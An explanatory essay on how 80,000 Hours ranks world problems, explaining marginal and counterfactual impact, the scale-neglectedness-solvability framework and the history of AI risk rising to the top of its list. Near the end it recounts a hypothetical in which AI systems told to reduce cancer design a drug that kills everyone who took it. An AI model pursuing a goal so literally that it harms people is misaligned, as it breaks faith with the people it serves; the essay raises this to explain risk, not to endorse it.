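# How career rankings and marginal-impact reasoning steered people into AI safety

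## What are career rankings, and what does it mean to reason at the margin?

80,000 Hours is a charity that researches careers and gives free advice on using them to do good. Its advice centres on a ranked list of world problems, which runs from power-seeking AI systems through engineered pandemics to factory farming and climate change. The ranking is the charity's best guess at where one additional person could do the most good, given how many people already work on each problem. Risks from advanced AI have topped the list since 2016, and in 2025 the charity turned most of its effort towards them. By its own count, it has helped more than 1,000 people move their careers towards work on AI risk.

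Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011. Todd, a physics and philosophy student, had landed a job in investment management but doubted that he would find it meaningful. In *Why read this guide?*, the introduction to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, he traces the idea to a lunchtime seminar where the ethicist Toby Ord went through hundreds of studies on the cost of saving lives. The most expensive treatments in poor countries cost less than much everyday care in Britain, and the cheapest, such as childhood vaccination, saved lives hundreds of times more cheaply still. (The original analysis overstated its top result, as Todd concedes in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems*, but the spread stayed wide after correction.) If ways of helping people differed that much, careers might too. Ord introduced Todd to MacAskill, then a philosophy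 doctoral student, and the two gave a lecture on the question. Five of the thirty or so people who attended decided to change their plans completely, and several asked for an organisation.

80,000 Hours was called High Impact Careers for its first year or so, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry. Its current name refers to the number of hours in a career, assuming 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Todd argues that if thinking harder about your career made those hours just 1% more useful, it would be worth spending up to 800 hours on that thinking.

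The founders belonged to a circle that grew into effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and to act on the answer. MacAskill told Yascha Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that the principle is uncontroversial and that the real disagreements are about what follows from it, such as which causes and careers to choose. The charity still counts itself part of the movement, and its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025 that also funds a good deal of AI safety work. 80,000 Hours draws on Coefficient Giving's research when it ranks problems, so Coefficient Giving helps fund the advice, informs it, and pays for some of the jobs it leads to.

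### How the advice reaches people

Each problem on the list has a profile, an article that judges how pressing the problem is and explains how people can work on it. Career reviews do the same for lines of work. 80,000 Hours also has a job board, a podcast, a headhunting service that introduces candidates to hiring managers, and a video team. One of the team's films, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had passed three million views by the time of 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026).

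One-to-one advice is the scarcest of these services. By early 2026 the charity had advised more than 7,500 people this way, mostly English speakers between 18 and 45. It selects the applicants it expects to help most. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, an automated system screens applications first, and its decision may stand without further review where staff are confident that it matches their own judgement.

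In 2026 an AI adviser joined the charity's human advisers, and anybody can use it without applying. JP Addison, who works on it, writes in *AI uplift for careers* (2026) that it runs on Claude Fable, a model made by Anthropic, one of the employers that the charity's readers ask about. The team tests whether the adviser will agree with a user who rightly thinks a job is out of reach, instead of offering empty encouragement. Addison admits that some of its answers are poorly calibrated. He says the adviser will help users find a job in animal welfare if they ask for one, but tells them about AI safety if they ask which cause to put first.

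More than 3,000 people have told the charity that they changed their career plans significantly because of it and expect to do more good as a result. These are self-reports, and it is harder to know how many would have made the same change anyway. The charity teaches its readers to ask this kind of question about themselves.

### What AI safety work is, and who employs people to do it

AI safety work aims to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The technical part is research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and control (keeping a system from doing damage even if alignment has failed). The field also includes policy, journalism, event planning and payroll. For example, 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* was written by someone who used to cover religion and medieval history. The employers fall into four groups.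 Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and hire for both safety roles, which aim to reduce the risks, and capabilities roles, which make the systems more powerful. Nonprofits include the Center for AI Safety and the think tank RAND. Several governments have set up institutes to test and study AI models. Universities house research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Rosie Campbell, whom 80,000 Hours had advised, became assistant director.

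80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work to reduce the risks from AI, and Todd estimates that around 1,000 work on alignment and control. In a field this small, a single new employer can noticeably increase the total. In the autumn of 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which hoped to have 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

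### Average, marginal and counterfactual impact

Suppose 99 volunteers clean a beach and collect 990 kilograms of litter, or 10 kilograms each. If one more volunteer had joined them, the total would have been 992 kilograms, because the 99 left little behind. The average would still be nearly 10 kilograms per person, but the extra volunteer would have added only 2. This is true even if that volunteer worked as hard as anyone and filled a bag, because the others would have collected most of that litter anyway.

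Those 2 kilograms are the volunteer's marginal impact, which is the good one more person does given what others are already doing. If V(n) is the total good that n people do, the average impact is V(n)/n and the marginal impact of the next person is V(n+1) − V(n). Effective Altruism Concepts' *thinking at the margin* gives an example in which a thousand people have each produced 10 units of value in some area and one more person would produce 5. If that person joins, the average will be 10,005 divided by 1,001, or just under 10, but they should decide whether to join based on the 5 units they would add.

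Economists call it diminishing returns when each additional worker adds less than the one before. Effective Altruism Concepts treats this as the normal case, but there are exceptions. If it takes ten people to drag a wrecked boat off the same beach, the first nine achieve nothing without a tenth, and the tenth person's marginal impact is removing the whole boat.

The charity's usual real-life example is medicine. Greg Lewis, a doctor and an early reader, worked with the staff to estimate how much health one more doctor adds. 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?* reports that, across countries, ill health falls steeply as the number of doctors rises, but the curve is nearly flat above about 150 doctors per 100,000 people. Britain has about 320. After accounting for this and for the contributions of nurses, drugs and hospitals, Lewis estimated that a British doctor adds roughly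 100 years of healthy life over a career, which the charity converts into about three lives saved. Countries with many doctors also tend to be richer and better fed, and a comparison between countries can't fully separate the effects of wealth and diet from the effect of doctors. Todd says the true figure could be up to ten times higher, or a lot lower.

Lewis also had to account for the fixed number of medical school places when making the estimate. If a student turns one down, the next applicant takes it, so the country doesn't lose a doctor. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened if you hadn't, so it includes what other people would have done in your absence. The marginal sum above assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. On the beach, if the organiser had a waiting list and somebody equally able would have come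 instead, the hundredth volunteer's counterfactual impact on the litter is zero, although it frees the other person's morning for something else. The charity's writers use the term "replaceability" for the extent to which others would fill the gap in this way.

Counterfactual impact can be negative even when the visible result is good. In 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a bystander at an accident pushes the paramedics aside and revives the victim, but damages the victim's spine. The paramedics would have achieved a full recovery, so the only difference the bystander made was the spinal injury. The same article considers a fundraiser who brings in £1,000. If total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income, most of that money would have gone to other charities anyway, and the fundraiser does good only if this charity uses it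 better. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption about total giving. An appeal that raised money people would otherwise have spent on themselves would deserve much more of the credit.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a particular person's work, so their marginal impact has to be estimated. Todd does this for David Nalin, a physiologist who helped to develop a cheap salt-and-sugar drink for people with diarrhoea. The therapy has saved some 50 million lives over about 40 years, or 1.25 million a year. Someone else would no doubt have found it eventually, so Todd supposes that Nalin brought it forward by five months, which would mean he saved a little over 500,000 lives. That is about a hundredth of the total, but still an enormous number. The five months are "just a guess", in Todd's words, and if the true figure were ten months, the estimate would double.

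### Moving the needle

Someone reasoning at the margin asks whether their effort in a job would change the outcome enough to matter, or, in everyday terms, whether it would "move the needle". This is a different question from whether the cause is good. Cleaning the beach is a good cause no matter who is considering it, but whether you would move the needle depends on how many people got there before you, what they have left undone and what you can do that they can't. One person can therefore truthfully answer yes and the next person no about the same cause.

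So the problem that deserves the most resources overall may not be the best one for the next person to join. 80,000 Hours looks for problems that are large in scale, neglected and solvable, and how neglected a problem is depends on how much other people are already doing about it. Preventing engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year by the charity's estimate, about one five-hundredth of what goes to climate change. The charity counts this in favour of working on pandemics, even though it agrees that climate change needs more money too. It concedes that its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice.

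Judging what is "enough to matter" also requires deciding how to treat long odds. Todd treats a 90% chance of helping 100 people as roughly equal to helping 90 people for certain. By the same arithmetic, a job that will most likely change nothing can still count as very valuable if the unlikely success would be big enough. The charity is open to problems where it is unclear whether work has much effect at all. It calls this openness one of the more controversial drivers of its ranking, and acknowledges that others prefer causes where they can be more confident of helping. Much of the case for AI safety careers depends on which of these attitudes a reader takes, I think more than on any figure for how many people already work in the field.

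In the Hindustan Times in July 2026, a reviewer of Todd's book raised a more personal worry, that focusing on maximising good implies only one choice is ever truly right, and that judging everything this way could drive anyone mad. In his guide, though, Todd treats doing good as one part of a good life, alongside personal and artistic goals, and tells readers to respect other people's rights while pursuing it.

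### Which problem, which work, which employer

Career advice can influence which problem someone works on, what kind of work they do and which employer they choose. A person may follow the advice on one of these and ignore it on the others.

The problem ranking bears on the choice of problem, which Todd thinks could raise a person's impact more than 100 times and would therefore be the most important part of the decision. The advice to move into AI safety has recently become blunter. In *It's still up to us in 2027* (2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez recalls giving hedged answers to people who asked whether to leave good work in global health or animal welfare for AI safety, and says that the hedging is over. Yet the charity also holds that a job that suits you better can multiply your impact 100 times, which can make a lower-ranked problem the better choice. Since both multipliers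 are rough guesses of similar size, a reader can't decide what to do from the ranking alone.

80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* describes five career approaches: research, government and policy, communicating ideas, building organisations, and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. The charity strongly emphasised earning to give in its early years, then moved towards direct work from about 2015. Someone who agrees that AI risk comes first might therefore write software for a bank and fund researchers, or work for a legislator.

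The rank of a problem and the value of research don't determine which employer someone should choose. A researcher who studies how to detect deception in AI models might work at a university, a government institute or Anthropic. At a frontier AI company, the safety researcher's colleagues include the people making the models more powerful, and the researcher may help them, restrain them or make no difference to them. Someone can accept everything the charity believes about the importance of AI risk and still think it a mistake to take a job at such a company.

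## How do advisers work out where one more person does the most good?

Nobody can look up how much good one more person would do on a problem, and a single overall guess isn't much use. 80,000 Hours therefore splits the question into three smaller ones. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the split as a multiplication:

good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

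Scale is the good done per "% of the problem solved", solvability is the "% of the problem solved" per "% more resources", and neglectedness is the "% more resources" per extra person. Multiplying the three cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% more resources", which leaves the good done per extra person, the figure the adviser wanted to know.

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year and 500 people are working on it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 10,000 lives a year. Assume also that 1% more effort would solve another 0.02% of the problem. One more person adds 0.2% to the effort, so they would solve 0.004% of the problem and save 40 lives a year.

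The equation is true of any problem by definition, because the middle terms cancel. (In calculus, this is the chain rule. If V is the good done, s the share of the problem solved and R the resources, then dV/dR = dV/ds × ds/d(ln R) × 1/R, and neglectedness is the 1/R.) People disagree only about the numbers that go into it. Anyone can roughly count the people in a field, but scale depends on what you value, and solvability is a forecast.

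The usual alternative is to compare what past projects achieved per dollar. Health economists measure this in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. The method works well for malaria nets. It works badly for political campaigns, because their circumstances keep changing, and even worse for original research, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take. AI safety is mostly research and policy, so an adviser who wants to compare it with malaria nets needs something like the three factors.

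Coefficient Giving devised the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that has since closed. At first the advisers scored solvability qualitatively, so multiplying the three factors didn't give a meaningful quantity. 80,000 Hours fixed this in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (February 2017), which redefined solvability as the percentage of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. The charity expected a doubling to remove 10–100% of the damage from an easy problem, and perhaps 1% from one where progress is slow.

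The stricter definition also makes it harder to count one fact twice. With a looser one, someone might rate a problem as solvable because nobody has tried the obvious things yet, then rate it as neglected because nobody works on it.

### The scores that 80,000 Hours used to publish

For several years the charity scored problems numerically on each factor. The quantities vary enormously between problems, with about $300 billion a year spent on global health, for example, and under $100 million on fighting factory farming. The charity therefore used a logarithmic scale on which every two points meant a factor of ten, so a problem that received ten times as much money as another scored two points lower on neglectedness. Readers could add up the three scores because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

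Robert Wiblin, who wrote the charity's profile of AI risk in about 2017, gave these scores:

| Factor | Score | Estimate behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would shrink the risk by around 1% |

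The total is 27. According to the charity's conversion table, one extra person working on a problem with 28 points lowers existential risk by 0.001%. An existential risk is one that could permanently destroy humanity's future potential, by extinction or by locking in a much worse world. At 27 points, the reduction is about 0.0003%, or three in a million. You can get the same answer by taking 1% of a 3% risk and dividing it by the hundred or so people it would then have taken to double the field. The charity called its conversions extremely approximate and preferred to use the scores only to compare problems.

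In 2016, 80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first among its ten focus areas and developing-world health last, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The charity rated AI more than a thousand times as promising as health, a lead of more than six points on its scale. The difference in spending alone would have produced a larger gap, but health scored higher on solvability because vaccines and bednets are known to work.

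Climate change scored 2 for neglectedness, six points below AI, so one person joining AI safety increased the effort there by a proportion a thousand times larger than one person joining climate work did. Factory farming scored 10 for scale, five points below AI, so the charity considered removing the danger from AI about 300 times as valuable as solving factory farming.

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours staff were reasonably confident that one problem was better to work on than another if its total was at least four points higher. They treated a gap of three points or less as a close call. Four points is a factor of 100, so they trusted the order only when the apparent difference was very large.

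A disagreement about climate change suggests that this caution was justified. The charity estimated that the world spent $100 billion to $1 trillion a year on preventing climate change, but it counted only $10–100 billion as "effective", because much of the money would have been spent anyway, wasn't aimed at the extreme risks or went to the wrong projects. *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019), a reader's post on the EA Forum, first proposed a neglectedness score of 6 instead of the charity's 2, a 100-fold difference in neglectedness. It then settled on 4, which would have raised climate change's total to 24, three points below AI's 27 and within the range of a close call.

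AI's score was also falling as funding grew. A later version of the charity's AI profile put funding at around $100 million a year, which would lower AI's neglectedness score by two points.

### Why the numbers went

The climate change profile still included its scores in March 2020, according to *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*. The charity later stopped publishing them. Arden Koehler, who ran its website, explained why in an EA Forum discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. She wrote that the staff hadn't been basing their views on the rough calculations, and that the numbers gave "a misleading sense of precision".

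Later profiles use mostly words and a few numbers. The *Health in poor countries problem profile*, for example, rates the problem as highly tractable. It also rates the problem as much less neglected than most of the others, because of the $300 billion a year.

Koehler also explained that, in place of the scores, she had surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings and discussed the results within the charity, which had two research staff at the time. She then decided how to combine the rankings herself, without a vote or a formula. She started from the existing list and adjusted it, and she acknowledged that her own views were likely to have an outsized influence.

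One participant in the discussion suggested combining the advisers' rankings by a formal method, as some forecasting teams do, or scoring whichever factors drove the staff's views. Koehler wasn't sure this would be worth the time and guessed that new scores would mislead in the same way. She said, though, that scale, neglectedness and solvability still shaped the staff's views substantially. Another participant asked how the charity weighed advisers' expertise against shared values. Koehler said the charity usually struggled to find credible experts who would give their time, and that people who shared its values tended to be keener to help. If so, its surveys will lean towards people who already agree with it, even if unintentionally.

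Dropping the scores also made the rankings harder to challenge. The reader who disputed the climate change profile could argue for a 4 because the charity had published a 2. With a label like "somewhat neglected", readers have a harder time finding the mistaken assumption and working out how much correcting it would change the ranking.

### A worked example

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. Mass childhood vaccination is one of the best things anyone can pay for, but governments and large foundations already pay for most of it, so it is a less likely choice for the next donor. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. Going from 1,000 workers to 2,000 would then do about as much good as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

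The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that doubling the number of people who work on an existential risk cuts it by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. If n people already work on it, one more person cuts the risk by

0.01 × log₂((n + 1)/n) ≈ 0.0144/n

One more person cuts the risk by about 1 in 70,000 if the field has 1,000 people, and by about 1 in 700,000 if it has 10,000. The gain shrinks gradually as people join. If the field grows from 1,000 to 2,000 people, the newcomers cut the risk by an average of 1 in 100,000 each, but the last of them cuts it by only about 1 in 140,000.

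I chose those two sizes because they are close to the charity's estimates of how many people work on alignment and control, and how many work on AI risk overall. A new alignment researcher belongs to both groups, so they could make their contribution look ten times bigger by choosing the smaller one. A fair comparison would also count only the part of the risk that alignment research can remove. The charity warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones (malaria looks more pressing than global health, for instance), and admits that a motivated person could raise or lower a problem's score by redefining it.

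The example's assumption of a whole percentage point is also generous. Wiblin supposed in his profile that a doubling would remove 1% of the risk, which is 0.1 percentage points if the risk is 10% and 0.01 if it's 1%. On those figures, each extra person reduces the risk by a tenth to a hundredth as much as in the example.

### Why such small chances might still matter

About 8 billion people are alive today. If the catastrophe would kill all of them, cutting its probability by 1 in 700,000 saves around 11,000 lives in expectation. Dividing that by 100, to match the most pessimistic reading of Wiblin's figures, still gives about 110 lives, compared with the three or so that Greg Lewis estimated a British doctor saves over a career. The extra person will almost certainly make no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. This didn't affect scores under the charity's method, because the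 method treated long odds as Todd does.

That sum leaves out everyone who might live later. The 80,000 Hours career guide includes a deliberately oversimplified calculation of how many people that could be. If the Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years and there is one generation per century, a million generations are to come. The guide compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The second is only about 1% worse for people alive today, but it also prevents all later generations from existing. Someone who gives those generations full weight could multiply the 11,000 lives by roughly a million.

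They could do so only if humanity would otherwise survive that long. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised such calculations, and a university teacher raised his work in the discussion with Koehler. The teacher said that the enormous benefits require people to reduce the risk now and keep it low for a very long time afterwards, which is probably more than one career can achieve. If humanity faced a 10% chance of destruction from any cause every century, it would last about ten more centuries on average, so the multiplier would be closer to ten than to a million. Koehler accepted that reducing existential risk is probably not of "astronomical" value and can't stand in for every other consideration, but she thought it was still very valuable.

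The charity's old scoring table gave future people some weight, but far less than a million generations' worth. It treated a 1% cut in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. The 8 billion people alive today have perhaps 40 years left each, so 1% of their remaining time is about 3 billion years. Saving a billion years annually would exceed that in the fourth year.

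80,000 Hours says that problems related to AI would stand out less in its ranking if it gave up its concern for future generations, its focus on catastrophes, its openness to uncertain work and its belief that AGI is likely to transform the world soon. Factory farming and global health would then move up, and global health might come first if 80,000 Hours also stopped counting animals. But if it kept only the belief that transformative AGI could arrive by 2030, it thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly stay on top because of the danger to people alive now. So to reject the ranking, a reader who doesn't care about the distant future would also have to doubt that the catastrophe is likely or that extra people can do much to prevent it.

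### Adjusting for the person

Everything so far treats the extra person as average. To correct for this, the charity suggested adding up to four points for personal fit. Zero meant you had no relevant skills or couldn't motivate yourself to do the work, two meant a reasonable match, and four meant you could become a world leader in the field. Four points is a factor of 100 on the same logarithmic scale, so fit could reverse any ranking the charity considered close, and some rankings it didn't consider close.

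80,000 Hours emphasized personal fit because, in its view, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. The spread is wider in research and entrepreneurship than in many other kinds of work. Fit with a problem matters less for someone who earns to give, because a charity can spend a donation equally well whatever the donor's talents. 80,000 Hours also warns that people underestimate how interested they could become in a new subject, so a low score for fit may only mean that someone hasn't tried the work yet.

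In the late 2010s, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, another charity in the movement, tried to put a money value on staff. They surveyed leaders of effective altruism organisations, asking how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. The answers were in the hundreds of thousands of dollars for junior staff and in the millions for senior ones. Taken literally, these figures meant that almost anyone who could get such a job would do more good in it than by earning to give, since hardly anyone can donate millions of dollars in three years.

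People in the movement later doubted these figures, with good reason. The question was hypothetical, and nobody had to pay anything. A leader who had just spent months filling a post might include the trouble of filling it again in their answer. The surveys also asked about people already hired, who are likely to be better than the next applicant. Someone deciding whether to apply needs to know how much more they would achieve than the runner-up, which could be far less than the value of having the post filled at all.

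### Adjusting for time

The framework compares one year of work with another but doesn't account for how many years are left. This matters if human effort might soon be unable to change how things turn out with AI. Claire Zabel, who made grants for Open Philanthropy for many years, has calculated how much useful work people would lose by delaying in that case. Suppose you have a year left in which your work could make a difference, and moving into the field would take three months. You would have nine useful months if you started today and eight if you started in a month, so the delay would reduce your useful work by a ninth, or about 11%.

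If T months remain and switching takes s months, a month's delay loses 1/(T − s) of the useful time, so the argument weakens quickly as T grows. 80,000 Hours reports in its 2026 guide that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus had fallen from 50 years to five since 2020. With five years left, less than 2% of the useful time is lost to a month's delay, and with ten years left, less than 1%. Zabel's calculation therefore depends mostly on her premise about how little time there is.

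Hurrying also conflicts with the advice about fit. In Zabel's example, a month spent trying out different kinds of work is worthwhile if it raises the value of the remaining eight months by more than an eighth. If fit can change a person's impact tenfold, an improvement of that size seems plausible, at least for someone who doesn't yet know what they're good at. A month spent only putting off the decision has no such benefit. Long training is harder to justify when time is short, because a two-year degree is useless to someone with only a year left, however much career capital it would otherwise have brought.

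### Where the framework is weakest

The logarithmic rule gives strange results for very small fields. In the worked example, the eleventh person to join would cut an existential risk by about 1 in 700, which is hard to believe of a typical recruit. A new field may have no journals, funders or employers, and its first members may achieve little until there are enough of them to build these things. In that case, each new person adds more than the last for a while, as with the boat that takes ten people to drag off the beach.

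80,000 Hours accepts that returns could increase at very small scales, but isn't sure that they do, because the first people to work on a problem also find out whether it's worth anyone else's time. It thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole fields. It was also reluctant to give very high scores for neglectedness, and assumed that any problem was getting at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search had shown otherwise. These replies seem reasonable for alignment research, which has had time to build organisations and attract funders, but they are less reassuring about AI-enabled power grabs, which the charity describes as a completely new field with only a handful of people in it.

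A field may also be empty for a good reason. The charity agrees that neglect is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people affected. It thinks this happens often because the world is inefficient at doing good, and that it happens most with future generations, who can't vote or buy things. That is plausible as a general rule, but it doesn't explain why any particular field is empty. For example, many scientists think ageing is extremely hard to prevent, which is one reason so few of them try.

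Of the three factors, solvability has the least evidence behind it. The charity says it is typically the hardest to score, and that where a problem needs new techniques, the scores usually come from judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. For AI, the charity judged that doubling the effort would cut the risk by around 1%. It kept this figure in the later profile, after funding had grown roughly tenfold. Ten times the money is a little over three doublings, so if the estimate was right, about 3% of the risk should have gone, which is too small a change for anyone to have detected. Over the same period, the charity's estimate of the risk went from "between 1 and 10%" to "something like 10%".

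The solvability score also has to account for indirect work, which neglectedness leaves out. When the charity scores neglectedness, it counts only direct effort, meaning work by people who are deliberately trying to solve the problem. But biomedical researchers who have never thought of themselves as fighting ageing have probably done most of the work against it. The charity says such a problem will score lower on solvability, because others have already tried many of the promising ideas. This is sound in principle, but it adds another unknown to the most speculative of the three numbers. The same difficulty arises with AI, because a company that makes its chatbot follow instructions better to satisfy customers may or may not be reducing the risk that worries safety researchers.

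The solvability scale also had no negative scores for problems on which extra people might do harm. Its lowest score, zero, meant that doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem. Yet Wiblin's profile warned that it was easy to do more harm than good in AI strategy and policy. Someone might encourage an arms race by telling governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals, or discredit the field with poor analysis. If one recruit in ten does serious damage, a recruit's average effect could be far lower than an estimate that counts only the benefits.

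If each of the three factors could be off tenfold, their product could be off a thousandfold, which is about the lead that AI had over developing-world health in 2016. All three errors would have to go in the same direction, and usually some of them will cancel out. But a problem that tops a long list is more likely than most to have errors that inflate its score. The charity once estimated that ending factory farming would raise the expected value of humanity's future by between 0.01% and 0.1%, and it's hard to imagine what evidence could show that this was too high or too low.

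80,000 Hours made several of these points itself. Its scores implied that some problems were 10,000 times better to work on than others, which it didn't believe. It said that a startlingly high score might be an unnoticed mistake, and that the future is so unpredictable that work on a seemingly unimportant problem could turn out to be very useful. It now says that extra work on the top problems could be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on more familiar causes, such as education in rich countries. It also says that it never simply followed the scores, because common sense or a broader look at the evidence can do better than a precise but incomplete model.

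80,000 Hours defends its rankings mainly by arguing that people have to choose a problem anyway, and that those who refuse to compare problems end up choosing one without much thought. It claims only that careful guesses do better than random ones. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), written when the charity revised its list, says "we're confident that we don't have it right", and that it would be shocking if the charity did.

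This is a good answer to people who object to ranking problems at all. If the true differences between problems are anywhere near as large as the charity thinks, even a crude method will pick out some of the better ones. The argument doesn't help much with problems close together on the list, where the order could easily be wrong and a person's own abilities are likely to matter more. It also doesn't show whether the gap between AI and global health is large enough for a crude method to detect, because that depends on the same guesses about solvability and the value of the future.

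## How did AI risk come to lead the list?

AI risk has led the list since 2016, but Wiblin recalls that the people behind 80,000 Hours were sceptical when they first came across the argument in 2009. Global health won them over that year instead.

### From global health to future generations

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, a chapter of his 2026 book, Todd recounts with hindsight how the founders began with world income. Someone at the US poverty line is about 20 times richer than the world's poorest 800 million people. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, as the charity assumes, a given sum does about 20 times as much good for the poorer person.

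Todd also drew on data on treatment costs that Toby Ord had shown him. The best treatments prevented about 60 times as much ill health per dollar as the median one, and 15,000 times as much as the worst. Todd allows only a factor of five for choosing the best programmes, which gives 20 × 5, or 100 times as much good as a typical social programme in a rich country. As a check, he points out that health agencies in Britain and the US will pay more than $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has found charities that can save a child's life for $3,000.

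The figure of 100 compares the best programmes abroad with typical ones at home. 80,000 Hours puts the gap between the best of each at a factor of about 20. That was still a large difference, and many of the staff started giving at least 10% of their income to global health charities.

If a little research could reveal a hundredfold difference, more research might reveal another. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued that factory farming causes suffering on an even greater scale, and its victims have no money or votes. Campaigns against it receive about $400 million a year, under 1% of what donors give to international development. 80,000 Hours helped found Animal Charity Evaluators, which looks for the best ways to improve animal welfare.

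Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute then persuaded the founders that future generations are neglected for much the same reason. Todd gives the example of leaving broken glass in a forest. If it's wrong to do this when a child will step on the glass tomorrow, it's hard to see why it would be fine when a child will step on it in 100 years. Once the founders took future generations into account, they turned to existential risks.

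Climate change was the obvious candidate to lead the list. Todd's main point about it is that even the worst scenarios of the UN's climate panel, with 6°C of warming, leave most of the Earth habitable. He also compares a pessimistic estimate, in which warming cuts world output by 30%, with economic growth of 2.5% a year. After 75 years, people would be about six times richer than today without the cut, and 4.2 times richer with it. This assumes that growth continues despite the warming, which is part of what pessimists doubt.

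Pandemics looked more dangerous and received far less money. Major ones arise every few decades, and Todd thinks an engineered disease could kill more than 90% of the population. The charity was writing about the threat by 2014, six years before COVID-19.

### The first published list

Documents from the time show a less orderly search than Todd's account, in which each step seems to lead to a bigger problem. The first list 80,000 Hours published, *Which cause is most effective?* (January 2014), put none of these problems at the top. Research into priorities and promoting effective altruism shared first place, because both would help people find and pursue the best causes, whatever those turned out to be. Of the eleven causes, global catastrophic risks came third, factory farming fifth and global health sixth.

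The charity listed AI under catastrophic risks rather than giving it its own entry. AI appeared there alongside synthetic biology and distributed manufacturing, as a technology that might emerge this century and pose some of the largest dangers. The charity called this "an unusual view we take seriously".

Each cause had scores out of five for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, an early version of scale, solvability and neglectedness. Catastrophic risks got 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness. Tractability was low because nobody knew which efforts would work, and research on the dangers of synthetic biology might help someone discover a dangerous use for it. Factory farming and global health each got only 2 for importance. The charity explained that ending factory farming didn't seem to be among the best ways to improve the long-run future. So concern for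 future generations was already lowering the rank of other causes before AI was on the list.

The staff described the list as "just informed guesses" and asked readers not to read too much into the order. They didn't stick strictly to their own scores, ranking research policy fourth with a total of 9.5, ahead of factory farming and global health with 10 each. They also admitted a conflict of interest, because the top two causes were the ones 80,000 Hours and its parent charity worked on. They were more worried that, in the future, the effort already spent on a cause might make them slow to notice evidence against it.

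Another early page, 80,000 Hours' *The four big challenges*, is undated but predates the charity's first profile of AI risk. It covers the four causes with the most support in the charity's community, which were global poverty, factory farming, catastrophic risks and working out how to have the greatest impact. By then AI stood out among the catastrophic risks. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had recently expressed support for work on AI risk, and only "a handful of researchers" were doing any. The charity still acknowledged that AI might not be the most immediately pressing issue.

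### Why 2016

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Two years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted that this would take ten years. Todd says the charity decided in 2016 that AI was the most likely cause of the next change in human history on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, partly because of the Go result.

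The first AI problem profile followed in April. In the announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), 80,000 Hours said that many experts saw a significant chance of machines surpassing human abilities this century, that the results could be very good or catastrophic, and that total funding for research on the danger was "well under $10 million a year". The charity said the main way to help was research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics, and promised readers the reasons for and against thinking the problem highly pressing.

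AI came first in that year's ranking. Effective Altruism Concepts records that the charity sorted its focus areas into "recommended" and "sometimes recommended". The two areas that had led in 2014 were still recommended, but they now ranked below AI, and global health had dropped to "sometimes recommended". Readers who disagreed with the charity's assumptions could change them in a quiz and see a different ranking.

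A game of Go is decent evidence about how soon powerful AI might arrive, but hardly any evidence about whether people will be able to control it or whether research would help. 80,000 Hours relied on arguments for that part of the case.

### How the case for AI changed

In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Wiblin (2017) set out those arguments at length. He started with a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. Of the 29 who replied, more than half thought it more likely than not that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2050. He then argued that a very capable machine would pursue its assigned goal literally. In his example, a drug company's algorithms are given the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer, and they design a drug that prevents cancer but also, years later, kills everyone who took it, before they are old enough to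 develop the disease.

Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were working directly on the problem, and over 100 times as much money was going into making AI more powerful. He answered the objection that experts disagreed by saying that you don't need to be certain your house will burn down before you buy fire insurance. This argument justifies doing something about AI risk, but it doesn't show that AI should come first, because it applies to any serious risk. The ranking depended on his estimates of how large the danger was and how much extra work would help.

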